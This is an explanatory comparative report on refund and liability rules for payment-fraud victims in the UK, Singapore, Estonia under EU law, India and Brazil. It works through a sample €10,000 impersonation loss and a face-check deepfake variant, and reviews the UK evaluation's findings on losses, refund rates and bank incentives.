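British banks and payment firms have had to refund victims of authorised fraud since October 2024. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, sets out the terms. The victim's bank normally pays within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the money covers half. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse a customer who did not take enough care, for instance by ignoring relevant warnings or reporting late. It can do neither if the customer's vulnerability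 materially affected their ability to resist the scam.

The rules protect individuals, very small businesses and charities. They do not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or transfers between a person's own accounts unless the criminal controls the receiving account. For unauthorised fraud, older rules require the customer's bank to refund the money by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. Customers bear the whole loss only if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness.

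### Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework

In Singapore, a bank or phone company pays only if it neglected a listed duty. The Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024 and assigns losses by what Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) calls a "waterfall" approach. The bank is first in line and pays if it failed to impose a 12-hour wait on new digital tokens, send real-time alerts, or offer a reporting line and an emergency block at all hours. After a public consultation, the authorities added fraud surveillance to the bank's duties, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2024). The mobile operator pays if the bank met its duties but the operator failed to block messages with forged sender names or known malicious links. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

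The framework applies to unauthorised transactions that arise from phishing, according to the telecoms regulator's consultation page, IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2023). In practice, the victim must have typed credentials into a fake site or app. This excludes payments victims make themselves, codes they read out over the telephone, and malware. Phishing made up about 2% of Singapore's scam losses in the first half of 2026, so the framework could have shifted at most that share of losses away from victims. The framework is a set of guidelines and gives victims no statutory right to a refund, though it creates expectations of payouts, according to Rahmat Lim's *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, Telcos and Consumers for Phishing Scams* (2024).

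### Estonian victims under EU law

Estonian victims of unauthorised fraud have had a stronger claim to a refund since 15 October 2026. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) concerned a Polish woman selling something online, whose supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the thief transferred about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent. The Court held that a bank must refund the customer by the end of the next business day. It may then try to recover the money from the customer, but it must prove gross negligence. A bank may withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the authorities.

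The ruling also binds Estonian courts. It gives an Estonian bank that wants to avoid an immediate refund a reason to argue that the customer authorised the payment, and a PIN2 signature is its best evidence. Current law gives no general right to a refund for authorised payments. The main exception is a transfer that went to the wrong recipient because a bank failed to run the name check properly.

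A new Payment Services Regulation will change both halves of this. The Council adopted the agreed text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, the final vote is due on 14 December, and the rules apply 21 months after they enter into force (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). If they enter into force in January 2027, Estonians can rely on them from October 2028.

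The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires a bank to refund a consumer in full when a criminal uses "communication channels attributed to" the bank to pose as it and manipulates the consumer into paying. The consumer must notify the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or to explain why it suspects the consumer of fraud or gross negligence, which it must prove.

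This rule may not cover much Estonian fraud. Parliament's 2024 version would have covered criminals posing as "any other relevant entity of a public or private nature", according to Better Regulation's *Article 59 Impersonation fraud* (2024), but the agreed text covers only those posing as the consumer's own bank, which excludes false couriers and police officers. The usual Estonian script combines false bank clerks, couriers and police officers, and the text does not settle which caller counts when a false bank clerk hands the victim to a false police officer. The channel is another difficulty, because Estonian phone companies have pushed fraudsters towards foreign numbers, and a call from an unknown foreign number is hard to describe as a channel attributed to the bank. Better blocking of forged numbers could thus leave the remaining victims with a weaker claim. The rule does not protect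 companies or associations, so it would not have helped Hekotek, which is in dispute with its former finance chief over its loss.

Another article of the regulation should help Estonians who are tricked into entering PINs. A payment that a third party started or changed without the customer's consent will not count as authorised, even if the criminal used the customer's own credentials. A victim who thought the PIN would cancel a transfer would have a strong claim. But the regulation will also undo part of the October ruling by letting a bank withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates, if it has objective reasons to suspect gross negligence. If the bank proves gross negligence, the customer will bear the whole loss, so disputes will shift from whether the customer consented to how careless the customer was.

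Victims of fraudsters posing as police officers may still recover their losses under a rule on suspicious payments. A bank that has objective reasons to suspect fraud must suspend the payment, and if it does not, the payer bears no loss. An unusual payment is not enough reason by itself. The rule can favor banks that monitor payments badly, because they will have fewer suspicions on file. Placing the burden of proof on the bank reduces this problem, but supervisors would also have to check the quality of the monitoring.

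### India's rules from January 2027

The Reserve Bank of India issued new liability rules on 24 June 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027 (*Review of Framework of Limiting Customer Liability in Digital Transactions*, 2026). They extend the old protection for unauthorised transactions to "fraudulent electronic banking transactions". This category includes payments customers make themselves under coercion, intimidation or duress, according to *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026) by the Indian law firm Economic Laws Practice. "Digital arrest" fits this definition well.

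Customers get all their money back if the bank was negligent. They also get it all back if the failure was by a third party, such as a payment app or a phone company, and they reported the fraud within five days. Customers are liable only if the bank proves that they were negligent, for example by sharing a PIN or ignoring a specific warning that the payment was probably fraudulent. A careful customer who was deceived without any failure by a bank or third party is not liable for the loss, but does not clearly qualify for a reversal.

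A separate scheme compensates individuals who lose up to 50,000 rupees. They can receive 85% of the net loss, up to 25,000 rupees, once in a lifetime. The victim must report the fraud within five days to both the bank and the national cybercrime portal or helpline. The Reserve Bank and the banks on either side of the payment share the cost. The scheme covers only fraud in its first year.

The scheme would pay about 6,600 rupees on the average reported UPI fraud, which was about 7,800 rupees in the year to March 2025. It would pay nothing on the average digital-arrest loss in 2026, about 295,000 rupees. A victim who loses 50,000 rupees can receive 25,000 from the scheme, but one who loses 50,001 receives nothing.

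Indian courts have been strict with banks over unauthorised payments. In 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered HDFC Bank to repay about 3.8 million rupees to a customer whose phone line criminals had taken over. The court held that proof that a one-time code had been used was not enough to refuse a refund. That reasoning would apply just as well to proof of a face match.

### Brazil's courts

Brazil has no British-style refund rule, but victims who recover nothing through MED can sue. Precedent 479, issued in 2012 by the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for ordinary federal law, makes banks liable even when they are not at fault for third-party fraud that is part of the risk of banking. A bank can still avoid liability by showing that the customer or a third party was solely to blame.

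Liability therefore depends largely on whether the bank should have noticed the fraud. In a 2023 case involving a false bank employee, the court held the bank liable because the transactions did not fit the customer's habits. The court has been more lenient with banks that receive the money. In 2024 it ruled that a digital bank was not liable for a fake auction run by fraudsters who had held an account there, because the bank had followed the rules for opening the account. A British bank in that position would owe half the refund, however carefully it had opened the account.

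### One loss of €10,000

A caller poses as the customer's bank, using a forged version of its number, and says that thieves have got into the account. The caller persuades the customer to send €10,000 to a "safe" account. The customer makes the transfer in the genuine app, to a domestic account that is emptied within minutes, and reports the fraud to the bank and the police the same day. The customer is an ordinary consumer who shared no codes, and the bank showed no specific warning. The payment takes place in January 2027, except in the row for the EU's new rules.

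In the second version, the criminal passes the bank's face check by impersonating the customer, registers a new phone and sends the money, all without any action by the customer.

| Rules | The customer sends the money | The criminal passes the face check |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The two banks refund at least £8,600 of about £8,700, half each | The customer's bank refunds everything |
| Singapore | The customer bears the loss | The bank, if its own failing caused the loss |
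| Estonia, current law | The customer bears the loss | The bank refunds by the next business day |
| Estonia, new EU rules | The bank refunds everything | The bank refunds everything |
| India | Probably the customer, unless the bank was negligent | Probably the bank |
| Brazil | The bank, if the payment was out of character | The bank |

In Estonia under current law, and probably in India, changing one fact moves the loss to the bank. In the United Kingdom, the change makes little difference to the customer, but the customer's bank can no longer claim half from the receiving bank.

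Several of these answers depend on points that the rules leave open. In India, the outcome of the first version depends on whether a frightening lie counts as intimidation. If it does not, the payment may not be a "fraudulent transaction". The loss of about a million rupees is also 20 times the limit for compensation. In Singapore, a deepfake is not phishing, so the Shared Responsibility Framework does not apply to the second version unless the criminal also used credentials from a fake site. The Monetary Authority's separate user protection guidelines cover other unauthorised payments, but a customer would have to argue that the bank was at fault for accepting a false face. A bank with a certified liveness check might reply that it had done what could be expected of it.

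The answers would also change if the criminal had made the fake from a video call with the customer. EU law requires customers to take reasonable steps to protect their credentials, but nobody can keep a face secret, so appearing on a call should not count as gross negligence, though reading out a PIN during it might.

If the caller posed as the police instead of the bank, British victims would get the same refund, but Estonian victims under the new EU rules would get one only if the bank had reasons to suspect the payment and let it through.

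### What the UK evaluation found

Of the rules compared here, only the British ones have a large published evaluation. Frontier Economics used compulsory data returns from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of payments on the Faster Payments network, interviewed 25 organisations and surveyed others. It compared April to December 2023, before the final rules, with the first year after October 2024. To make the periods comparable, it counted only scams that victims reported within six months and adjusted for the summer peak in fraud.

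On that basis, losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Other published rates are higher because they leave out claims that banks judged ineligible. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives 88% for the 18 months to March 2026, and A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) cites 97% for in-scope claims. For a victim who does not yet know whether the rules cover their case, 65% is the best guide. Rates varied from 21% at one firm to 94% at another, though recording differences explain some of that gap.

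The fall in losses is harder to attribute to the rules, because they applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence is that the firms with the most fraud improved most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. This is consistent with liability forcing bad firms to improve, but firms picked out for an unusually bad period tend to do better afterwards anyway, and some were catching up from a low base. Interviews add some support. One firm said the prospect of paying refunds had been "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls.

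UK Finance's figures seem to contradict the fall, since authorised losses rose in 2025 and again in the first half of 2026. Frontier Economics attributes the 2025 rise to slow reporting. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, which would mean that many cases reported in 2025 began before the refund rules. This explanation weakens with time, because the same delay would mean that cases reported in early 2026 began at roughly the same time as the rules. If losses are still rising in 2027, slow reporting will not explain the increase.

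Some fraud also moved to authorised payments abroad, which the rules do not cover. Losses on these payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The firms' extra costs, mostly for prevention, were an estimated £44–56 million a year, which puts the net benefit at £17–29 million. Including expected savings on scams not yet reported, and attributing the whole £39 million increase in international fraud to the policy, changes the result to between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The policy may have prevented more than this if fraud would otherwise have grown, but nobody can measure that.

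### Incentives for banks and customers

The case for refunds is that banks can do more about fraud than customers can. A bank sees thousands of frauds and can change its systems, while most customers meet a skilled impersonator once, if ever. Under the British rules, a bank gains from any measure that costs less than the refunds it avoids. Under Singapore's framework, going beyond its listed duties does not reduce the refunds a bank owes. The British rules also split refunds between the victim's bank and the receiving bank. To look for mule accounts, receiving banks now have a reason they lacked when only the victim's bank paid.

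The first argument against refunding victims is that people who expect a refund may take less care. Frontier Economics found little sign of this. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution and 0.5% for being false. These figures are minimums, because they count only what banks were willing and able to prove. Firms told the researchers that the caution standard is hard to use, and a few suspected more false claims than they could show. One firm rejected over a quarter of its cases for lack of caution while others rejected none, a gap that reflects differences between the firms more than between their customers.

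In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew of the refund policy, and only half of victims had sought a refund. People cannot grow careless because of a rule they have never heard of. The evidence therefore suggests that refunds have had little chance to change behaviour so far, not that they create no moral hazard. The number of small purchase scams rose in spring and summer 2025, which could be because customers became less careful or because criminals split their demands into smaller payments. A bank could test whether refunds make customers careless by applying the £100 deduction to randomly chosen customers, telling them in advance, and comparing their later losses with those of other customers.

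The prospect of reimbursement probably encourages carelessness least in impersonation fraud. Someone buying cheap concert tickets may take a risk because the bank will cover the loss, but someone who believes thieves are emptying their account is not thinking about a refund.

Refunds can also lead banks to close customers' accounts. The average authorised fraud in Britain is £2,323, so the receiving bank's half of the refund is about £1,160. If an account earns the bank £50 a year, the bank loses money on it once the yearly chance of paying such a refund exceeds about one in 23. Closing the account is then rational even though its owner is very probably innocent. Students, new migrants and people with erratic incomes are the most likely to look suspicious. Frontier Economics found that the extra friction came mainly from payment checks and less from opening accounts, but it could not quantify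 the harm to people seeking banking services.

Small firms carry more risk than large ones. Total refunds did not rise, because lower fraud offset higher refund rates, but at one firm the increase in refunds equalled 2.6% of revenue. The Payment Systems Regulator has seen no firms leave the market. It planned a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

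Online platforms and phone companies could also prevent these frauds. Under the EU deal, a platform that knows of fraudulent content and leaves it up will have to compensate banks that refunded the victims, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Phone companies will have a duty to detect and prevent impersonation on their networks, but the article that creates this duty does not make them pay towards refunds.

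### When the identity service is at fault

If a criminal uses a faked face to pass a government identity check and then empties a bank account, these refund rules give the victim a claim against the bank but no direct claim against the state identity service. Whether the bank can pass the cost on depends on the country.

In India, the new rules list phone companies and payment intermediaries among the third parties whose failures entitle a customer to a full reversal. The list is open-ended but does not include UIDAI. If a criminal reset a UPI PIN with a faked Aadhaar face check, a bank could argue that UIDAI had failed. But the Aadhaar Act bars lawsuits against UIDAI for anything it does in good faith, so the bank would probably bear the loss. Banks that run the check on their own servers would have an even weaker case for blaming UIDAI.

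Singapore's framework assigns no duties to the Government Technology Agency, so a failed Singpass face check has no place in the waterfall.

Brazilian law is, in principle, more favourable to victims. The constitution makes the state liable, without proof of fault, for damage its agents cause. People could try to claim under this rule if criminals got into their gov.br accounts, but they would still have to link their loss to something the state did or failed to do.

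Estonia's digital identity system depends partly on a private company, SK ID Solutions. The EU's law on electronic identification makes such providers liable for damage they cause by negligently breaching it. Courts presume negligence by providers with the highest legal status unless the provider disproves it. Providers can limit their liability if they tell customers in advance. These liability rules would matter if a criminal used a faked face to open a Smart-ID account, but not if the victim had approved the new account at a caller's request.

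The new payments regulation will let banks claim compensation, up to the amount of the payment, from authentication companies that fail to provide the services a bank needs for strong customer authentication. This wording fits an outage better than a mistake. A service that runs normally but accepts the wrong person's face has still provided authentication of a sort, and the article does not specify whether that counts as a failure.
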